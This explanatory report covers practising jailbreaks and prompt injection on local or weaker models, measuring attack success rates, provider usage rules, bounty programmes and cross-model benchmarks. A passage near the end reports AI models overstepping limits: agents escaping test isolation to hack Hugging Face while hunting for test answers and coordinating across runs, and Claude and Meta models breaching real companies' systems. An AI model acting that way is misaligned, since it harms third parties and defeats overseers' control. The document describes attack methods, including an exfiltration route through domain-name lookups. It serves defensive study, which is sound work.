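# Practising attacks on local and weaker AI models, and what carries over to frontier systems

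## Practice targets, attacks and how success is counted

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it, usually with its developer's permission, to learn how it fails before someone hostile does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities. Some of the work is finding examples, since a single transcript of a model misbehaving is useful in itself. The rest is measuring how often an attack works and whether it works more often on one model than on another.

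Testers often practise on a stand-in, such as a model on their own hardware or an older one that a provider still offers, before moving to their intended target, a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time). How much of what they learn carries over depends on what the stand-in lacks and on what they count as a success.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. For example, if a developer has trained a model not to mock private individuals, a user who gets it to write a rude limerick about a neighbour has jailbroken it.

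A prompt injection is an instruction that makes a model disobey its developer or user. It is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a bookshop's assistant might have a system prompt (standing instructions that the application's designer places before the conversation) that restricts it to books. A customer who persuades the assistant to ignore that rule and provide a pancake recipe has carried out a direct injection.

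An attacker places an indirect injection in content that the model reads while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario built for a public competition, in which a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark a different email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the victim is the user, who sees a tidy summary and never learns that a deadline notice is missing.

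Researchers use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Vassilev and colleagues group jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks", while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which override the model designer's wishes, from prompt injections, which override the user's.

### Models and the systems around them

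Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. A tester who does this can observe the model's internal states and calculate how a change in the input would shift the output. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, so a tester can only send it text and see the output, sometimes with the probabilities behind it.

A production system is the deployed product, and the model is one layer of it. The operator adds a system prompt and often formatting that separates trusted instructions from untrusted text. Filters, many of them AI models themselves, screen inputs and outputs and can end a conversation. If the product is an agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox, the operator can restrict what the tools can access, inspect what they return and block dangerous actions. The outer layers are query limits, identity checks,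 logging and account bans.

### Kinds of stand-in

Testers use ordinary open-weight models so that they can run an attack as often as they like under fixed settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, testing eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. These models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

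An older or smaller hosted model lets people rehearse attacks against a provider's own safety training, through the provider's own interface. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for instance, comes in three variants, Terra, Luna and the most capable, Sol.

Deliberately vulnerable models are used for teaching. *Basileak*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, is a version of the open-weight Falcon 7B retrained to fail in instructive ways. Learners collect fake secrets over six stages, most built around one technique. The model repeats a fixed refusal up to three times before it gives in, so learners see that a scripted refusal does not stop a persistent attacker. Its developers score it at 74.5 out of 100, where a higher score means the model can be exploited more reliably. Clearing all six stages is evidence that a learner knows the techniques, but not that they would work on a model whose developer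 was trying to keep people out.

A safety-removed model, an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses, is used to test the rest of the system. In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, Red Hat's Roy Belio (2026) wanted to know which controls around an agent would hold if the model cooperated fully with an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were unsuitable because they refused every attack prompt. Another model complied with 83% of one set of prompts, which was still too few because the model's refusals, rather than the controls, could have stopped an attack. Belio chose an altered Qwen model that refused nothing.

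A hosted competition arena lets people practise attacks by hand, with permission and automatic scoring. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, releases four new target behaviours every Wednesday in its Proving Ground. Participants try to elicit them from anonymised models and may not use scripts to send their messages. The arena is an unusual stand-in because its models may well be frontier models, but the setting differs from that of the real target.

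### Three meanings of "weaker"

A practice target described as "weaker" may be less capable, less robust or less protected. A less capable model scores lower on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks of a stated kind and budget succeed more often against a less robust model. A less protected model has fewer external filters and controls.

In Anthropic's browser tests, the more capable of two models was much easier to attack until safeguards were added. The system card (the safety report published with a new model) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gives results for professional red-teamers' injections in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7%, about thirty times as many, against Claude Mythos 5, both in their reasoning mode. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes the Opus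 and Mythos classes as more capable. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, which flag malicious text in tool results and block dangerous actions, no attempt succeeded against either model, so testing only the protected product would not have revealed the difference between them.

The order can also reverse with the task. When the models operated a computer through its graphical interface, 2.25% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 0.82% against Mythos 5. In the GPT-5.6 family, the more capable models were also more robust. On a set of injections collected in an earlier competition, Anthropic put the chance of a success within 15 attempts at 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Across the 13 models in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31, not statistically significant) between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test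 of hard science questions.

Red Hat's experiment shows that a system can be protected from credential theft even when its model does not resist attacks. With no controls in place, attempts to steal credentials through the safety-removed model succeeded 50% to 67% of the time, depending on the type of attack. After Belio moved tool execution into a separate container that held no usable credentials, none succeeded, even though the model was just as compliant as before.

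### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that succeed. But as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers typically take a list of harmful requests, make one or more attempts at each, and report the share of requests for which an attempt worked, which is a rate of goals met rather than of successful attempts. When several attempts are allowed, the clearer label is ASR@k, the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

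The choice of k matters a great deal. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The rate rises only because the tester keeps trying, not because the attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues picked the best of 392 responses to each request for their own method, but used a single response for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

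Real test cases differ in difficulty, so the formula overstates how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. If each of ten cases falls to 10% of attempts, ASR@1 is 10% and ASR@10 is 65%. If one case always falls and the other nine never do, ASR@1 and ASR@10 are both 10%. Sol's results lie between these extremes. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply about 38% within 15 attempts if all cases were equally hard, but Anthropic measured 20.0%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread of difficulty with a beta distribution. The share of cases still unbroken after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α), much more slowly than the simple formula predicts, and α is small when many cases have a success chance near zero.

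*The Great Pretender* (2026) sets out a stricter rule, which counts a case as broken only if all k attempts succeed. Over ten attempts, an attack that works half the time scores 99.9% under the "at least one" rule and 0.1% under the "all" rule. The "at least one" rule suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and the "all" rule suits one who needs the method to work every time.

The measured success rate also depends on how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to score attacks that translate requests into less widely spoken languages. A check for the absence of stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses gave 62.7%, and an AI grader that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated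 the request back into English. Judges can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Static attacks are fixed in advance, while in adaptive attacks the attacker repeatedly revises the attack based on how the target responds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using the most successful attack of each type against each of several defences. The average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

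The gap can be far wider. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that change how the prompt is laid out, a benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can watch and adjust.

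Whether an attacker counts as adaptive depends on which model it adapted to. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan improved itself against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used it against the newest ones. Against those newer models, it was much closer to a static attacker than an adaptive one.

### Attempts, sessions and scenarios

The success rate for a set of attacks depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could try an attack in a chat and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The higher figure partly measures how well participants could recognise a promising response. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of chats succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

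*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) documents an earlier and larger Gray Swan contest that shows the same spread. Participants succeeded in about 62,000 of some 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The success rate was 12.7% per user session. It was 100% per target behaviour, because every model failed on every behaviour at least once.

| Test | Attempts | Sessions or submissions | Scenarios broken at least once |
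|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 22 models | 3.4% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 3.2% | 12.8% | – |
| The same competition, Claude Opus 4.5 only | 0.5% | – | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Anthropic, coding, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | – | 18% (7 of 40) |
| Anthropic, browser, Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | – | 55% (71 of 129) |

*Both Anthropic rows are for models in reasoning mode without extra safeguards.*

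The attempt rate suits an operator who wants to know how many of a thousand malicious emails will get through. The scenario rate better reflects the risk from a patient attacker with one goal. But scenario rates rise with the number of attempts, which differed widely across these tests. Anthropic's browser test used ten attempts per scenario, its coding test used 200, and the competition averaged more than 300 against Opus 4.5.

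## Why practitioners begin on local or weaker models

Anthropic's coding test involves 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. An outsider who sent that many attacks to a hosted model would risk hitting a rate limit or losing their account. In *AI Red-Teaming for Beginners*, Givre, who offers a course on the subject, advises newcomers to start on their own computer, where they can work "without rate limits or terms-of-service concerns", and suggests the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Practitioners may also want to keep a client's data private or retest against a model that has not changed, and beginners want some of their attacks to succeed.

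### What the providers prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards". Those who do may lose access, though they can appeal. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. It also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that permission appears among the rules on training other models and probably does not cover jailbreaks.

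Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the company's guardrails, for example through jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The rule also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud provider or a third-party app. Penalties range from a warning to termination, and opening a second account to get around a ban is a further violation.

Anthropic allows security research on systems the tester owns or has permission to test, but that exemption is in the section on breaking into computers and networks. The clause on jailbreaks has no equivalent. Suppose a shop builds a support assistant on Claude and hires someone to attack it. The shop can authorise attacks on its own servers, but on a plain reading the tester still needs Anthropic's permission before trying to jailbreak the model.

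Google's rules are similar. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters", with possible exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others. Google grants these at its discretion, so a tester cannot count on one. Google's enforcement page, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists prompt injection as an example of an attempt to get around its protections. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the tester's whole Google account, which is a serious risk to take for practice if the account also holds their email.

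How often providers ban well-meaning testers is a separate question from what their rules allow. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that the implicit threat of a ban deters independent safety research. Switching to a weaker hosted model does not remove that threat, because OpenAI's policy applies to both Luna and Sol. Testers who run an open-weight model locally have no provider account to lose.

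### Getting permission

Testers can apply to attack a frontier system, within narrow limits. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of third-party text hijacking one of its agents, for example to leak a user's data. The attack has to work at least half the time. An attack that works a tenth of the time would not qualify, although it would be useful to a criminal sending a thousand emails. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Researchers can apply to join these campaigns.

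Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to the company's most advanced model, with the live classifiers in place, for authorised red teaming only. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of requests) that draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem, so the programme is a poor fit for anyone who wants to build a public portfolio.

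In a separate programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks that get past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic designed those safeguards to block requests for help with penetration testing and red teaming, at least until it can better restrict such help to people it trusts. This gives testers another reason to keep a local model, since the frontier model may not draft attacks for them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers adjusted safeguards to security professionals who apply and qualify.

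Safe harbours deal with legal risk. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for companies that want outsiders to test their AI. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The US Justice Department had said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told the news site CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

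The scheme applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, the bank can give up its own right to sue, but it presumably cannot waive OpenAI's terms. A tester would need permission from both companies, and may well start on a local model while waiting for OpenAI's.

### Cost, privacy and a target that stays the same

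Givre recommends at least ten attempts before reporting a success rate, which is enough to show that an attack sometimes works, but not much more. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. A tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 1% of the time. Ten attempts would not settle a claim under OpenAI's 50% rule either, since an attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten.

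Testers who run a model on their own hardware can make hundreds of attempts with little more than time and electricity, though this is mostly true of small models. The compressed version of OWASP's Basileak takes up 4.8 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, while Red Hat's Roy Belio ran a 35-billion-parameter model on a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models that are cheaper to run are also likely to be less similar to frontier models.

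Confidentiality is a good reason to do some of the work on a local model. Givre tells testers to record the full system prompt, every earlier message and the complete output. On a client's job, those records may contain private instructions or customer data. If the tester develops the attack on a hosted model, the material goes to the provider. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish anything participants submit to its bounty programme. A local model keeps the material in-house during development, but if the client's product runs on a hosted model, the final test still has to go through the provider.

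The best technical reason to begin on a local model is probably that it doesn't change once downloaded. Suppose a tester finds an attack, the client adds a defence, and the attack then fails. On a hosted system, the defence may have worked, or the provider may have updated something. The model Anthropic gives its bounty participants changes with the live version, and the company says Fable 5's classifiers may change as it gets feedback. With a local copy, the tester can hold everything else fixed and change only the defence.

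The settings need to stay fixed too. Temperature controls how random the output is, and Givre warns that an attack may work at 0.7 and fail at 0.1. Compression may also affect results. OWASP's score of 74.5 for Basileak comes from 50 prompts on the compressed version, and the full version, almost three times the size, could score differently.

### Three training targets

Some course makers prefer targets that a beginner can beat, so that learners can see what a successful attack looks like. One such target is Basileak, a model that plays a failed samurai guarding a vault. OWASP compares it to Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a deliberately insecure website for security students. Its six stages begin with a plain refusal and move through false claims of authority, requests about redacted text, a supposed debug mode and enumeration, until the learner extracts the last secret piece by piece.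 OWASP tells people not to use Basileak to bypass the safety measures of production systems.

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Playground Labs are closer to a workplace chatbot. Amanda Minnich, Gary Lopez and Martin Pouliot designed the 12 exercises for the Black Hat security conference in 2024, according to Starlog's *Inside Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Playground*. In the first, the chatbot can read a file of passwords and the learner has to talk it into revealing them. Two others hide a secret word in the system prompt, and another has learners edit a mock web page that the chatbot will read. Software checks whether the password or secret word appears in the response, which avoids much of the trouble Nguyen and colleagues found with judges. The exercises all run on the same underlying software and get harder as the system prompt and filters change.

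The labs are only partly local. Each chatbot runs in a container on the learner's machine but sends its requests to an OpenAI model (Starlog does not specify the version), through either OpenAI's own service or Microsoft's Azure cloud. Learners therefore need an internet connection and pay for what they use, and the cost adds up for a large class. They are also bound by the provider's terms, even though Microsoft deliberately weakened the chatbot they are attacking.

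Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers up to 24 models, and participants who try to identify or name them risk disqualification. Each successful attack earns ten points, with extra recognition for being first, and participants must keep their methods private until 30 days after an event ends. The arena gives people permission to attack and a public record of their skill. It is less useful for measurement, because nobody outside Gray Swan can say which model and version an attack succeeded against. Givre tells testers to record that information among the first things they write down.

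### Why Red Hat used a model that never refuses

Belio chose a model with its safeguards removed so that refusals could not be mistaken for working controls. Of the ordinary models, Qwen3-80B cooperated most, complying with 83% of one set of prompts. Gemini 3 Flash complied with only 25% to 33% of the prompts that tried to misuse its tools. The altered Qwen3.5 complied with requests and, when a command failed, tried alternatives on its own.

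The drawback, according to Belio, is weaker reasoning and more made-up output, though the same article repeats a claim that this particular variant lost no capability. The difference matters because a less capable attacker may fail at a step that a more capable one would manage, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the controls had stopped the attack.

Belio sent 91 prompts to the agent in each of three set-ups. The first had no controls. The second moved tool execution into a separate container with restricted network access, and the third added a filter trained to recognise prompt injections.

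| Type of attack | No controls | Separate container, restricted network | Injection filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the wider cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions in encoded form | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the container | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Corrupting the agent's memory or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

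*Success rates in Red Hat's test. Ranges cover several sets of prompts.*

The samples are small. The 91 prompts fell into 15 sets of about six, so one extra success can raise a rate by some 17 percentage points. The apparent rise in memory attacks after Belio added the filter may be due to chance. A zero can also be due to chance, since an attack that works 39% of the time would fail six times in a row in about one case in twenty. The zero for stolen credentials is more convincing than its sample size alone would make it, because the container held no usable credentials to steal. The filter's zeros are less convincing. It let through plainly worded requests to read a system file and send it to an outside server, because its developers had trained it to spot attempts to override instructions.

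None of the controls reliably stopped the memory attacks. An agent is supposed to write to its own memory, and a malicious request to remember something looks much like an ordinary one. This weakness would not have shown up if Belio had used Claude Opus 4.6, which refused everything.

The rates describe a worst case and don't measure how robust an ordinary Qwen or Claude would be. Belio recommends first running standard attacks on the model the product uses, then testing the infrastructure with a model that cooperates.

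### What "safe" covers

OWASP calls Basileak "a safe, controlled sparring partner". "Safe" could mean that the tester is not breaking a contract, that the tester's own machine is protected, that nobody else gets hurt, or that the model produces nothing dangerous. Running a model locally mostly ensures the first, because there is no provider's usage policy to break, though the model's licence and any agreement with a client still apply.

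The risk to the tester's own machine depends mainly on what the model can do there. A chatbot that only returns text can do little damage by itself, but an agent that can run commands can do more. In Belio's first set-up, the agent's tools ran alongside 22 sensitive settings, including API keys, and the altered model revealed all of them. The separate container also leaked at first. Belio had blocked all outgoing traffic except domain-name lookups, but could still send a system file to a public server inside those lookups.

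A similar but much larger incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were not supposed to have internet access, but they could reach an internal server for installing software, and that server could reach the internet. The models found ways to make the server send requests for them. Separate runs also used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work.

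The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

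Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise.

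Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which made matters worse because the models took the real systems for part of the exercise. Isolation has to be built into the network and checked. Anthropic says it would have helped to test every route to the internet beforehand and monitor the runs live. Such incidents are hard to find afterwards. The first search missed a set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, before describing a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The company now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

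*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said in August that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access during a test. The model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service and made several changes inside that company's systems. Cyber Daily reports that Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed and said that no sandbox escape was involved.

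Someone practising on a small chatbot does not run this kind of risk. These were all highly capable models, given hacking tasks and run without the usual safeguards. But a tester who gives an open-weight model tools and a network connection comes closer to those conditions. In Anthropic's cases, Claude got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of its own models soon. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. A local model lacks those external safeguards, and one whose safety behaviour has been removed is unlikely to stop on its own.

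Harmful output, such as accurate instructions for making a weapon, is just as dangerous on a laptop as on a provider's server, and a local model has no provider's filter to catch it. The simplest precaution is to practise with harmless goals, as Basileak does with fake secrets and Microsoft does with secret words. Anthropic gives the harmful biological questions in its own bounty only to accepted participants and forbids them to share the questions. However, a model's ability to keep a secret word may be a poor guide to how a frontier system handles questions about pathogens, for which Anthropic uses dedicated classifiers.

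## Standardised tests of robustness across providers and generations

A tester who has beaten a practice target needs some idea of how much harder the next model will be. Standardised tests, which run the same attacks against many models, are the closest thing to a difficulty rating. In 2026 they showed very large differences, even among leading models tested in the same month. Their results also conflicted, and on one test an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop scored slightly higher than Claude.

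### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In June and July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, searched for universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

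The team started from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, while others add to it, for instance by giving the model a persona, encoding the text or sending a scripted follow-up. From more than 100 million valid combinations, the team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All were static attacks, because adaptive ones would have cost too much to run at this scale.

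Running every combination on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened the combinations first. Each had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. The screening probably lost few real jailbreaks, since one that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

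| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Expertise helped a lot against the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the expert had not tuned them to any particular model. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Across the ten pairings of domain with Grok or Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The same expertise produced no universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 or Sol, so someone could become very good at attacking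 Grok with this toolkit and still have no reliable attack on Claude.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A response counted as a jailbreak only if three automated graders agreed that it was harmful, relevant and detailed. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. The graders are unlikely to have missed many successes against the stronger models. Human reviewers read 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely complied in early runs, and ultimately found no jailbreaks.

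### What "above $14,200" means

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team found none for Fable 5 and Sol, so it calculated a lower bound on the cost instead.

The reasoning starts from the number of failures. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share that works is probably below about 0.3%, because a share that high would have produced at least one success 95% of the time:

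(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

An attacker drawing at random from the same pool should therefore expect to try at least about 330 combinations before finding one that works. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a dollar cost by multiplying it by the cost of testing each combination. They also adjust for near-duplicates, so that variations on one trick don't count as separate weaknesses.

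The bound depends on how long the team searched. If it had tested ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would be about ten times higher, even with the same models. Grok 4.5 has the same bound, $14,200, in biology, where neither search found a universal jailbreak. So the dollar figures can't show whether Fable 5 is any harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5 on biological questions. They also don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's responses, and who might succeed for less.

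The claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares a simple average with a bound calculated differently. The team also applied a single method to every model, which assumes an attacker tries each combination on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. Breaking Grok 4.5 would cost that attacker $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $307 to $581, leaving out biology. By this method, Fable 5 and Sol cost at least 69 times as much to break as Grok and at least 24 times as much as Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same whenever the team varied its assumptions.

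The individual prices are much less certain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, but the more careful method gives $206. The same announcement says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report requires an attack to work in only one domain and records no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology. All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

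### One message or a whole conversation

FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one main message and, in some cases, a follow-up written in advance. Cisco, the networking and security company, also tested attacks spread over longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the company sent 30,090 single prompts to 15 closed models from five developers and held 1,456 conversations with them, averaging about five prompts each.

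| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 against single prompts but clearly worse in conversation. Another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had a fairly high single-turn rate but the lowest multi-turn rate of all, 7.9%. Cisco held about 97 conversations per model, and if each counted once, the multi-turn gap between Nova 2 Lite and Opus 4.6 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

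All three Amazon models in the test resisted attacks better in conversation than in single prompts. If the conversations had simply continued the single-turn attacks, they should have succeeded at least as often, because extra turns can't undo an attack that has already worked. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in more than length, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. A tester can still use each column separately to compare models against the same kind of attack.

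When Cisco also tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the researchers had not seen such variation on any public benchmark or model card they reviewed, and the less robust setting was the default. Timm and colleagues ran their models at high reasoning levels (medium for the first screening of Fable 5 and Sol) because they expected that to make jailbreaks harder. A tester who practises on a model with reasoning off may find that half of the successful attacks fail on the same model with reasoning on.

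Help Net Security reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. The highest success rate against an open-weight model is thus only slightly above the rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model. Anyone choosing a stand-in would do better to check results for the particular model than to assume that open-weight models are easy to attack.

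### Gray Swan's tracker

Most of Cisco's headline results and all of FAR.AI's concern harmful answers. The most recent comparison for indirect prompt injection is Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models or model versions. Gray Swan writes the test items itself, drawing on attacks from its competitions, and keeps them private so that they do not end up in training data.

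iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Claude models were close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* also reports that open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones, and describes the measure as the chance of a compromise across 15 different attacks.

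Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It runs private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, has full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. The model with the worst injection score belongs to Nvidia, which is at least somewhat reassuring.

The tracker's safeguard scores for chemical and biological weapons give the chance of a break in a single attempt. On biological misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2%. Astra's score is not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3% on injection, which is the chance of a break within 15 attempts.

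### How much more do repeated attempts achieve?

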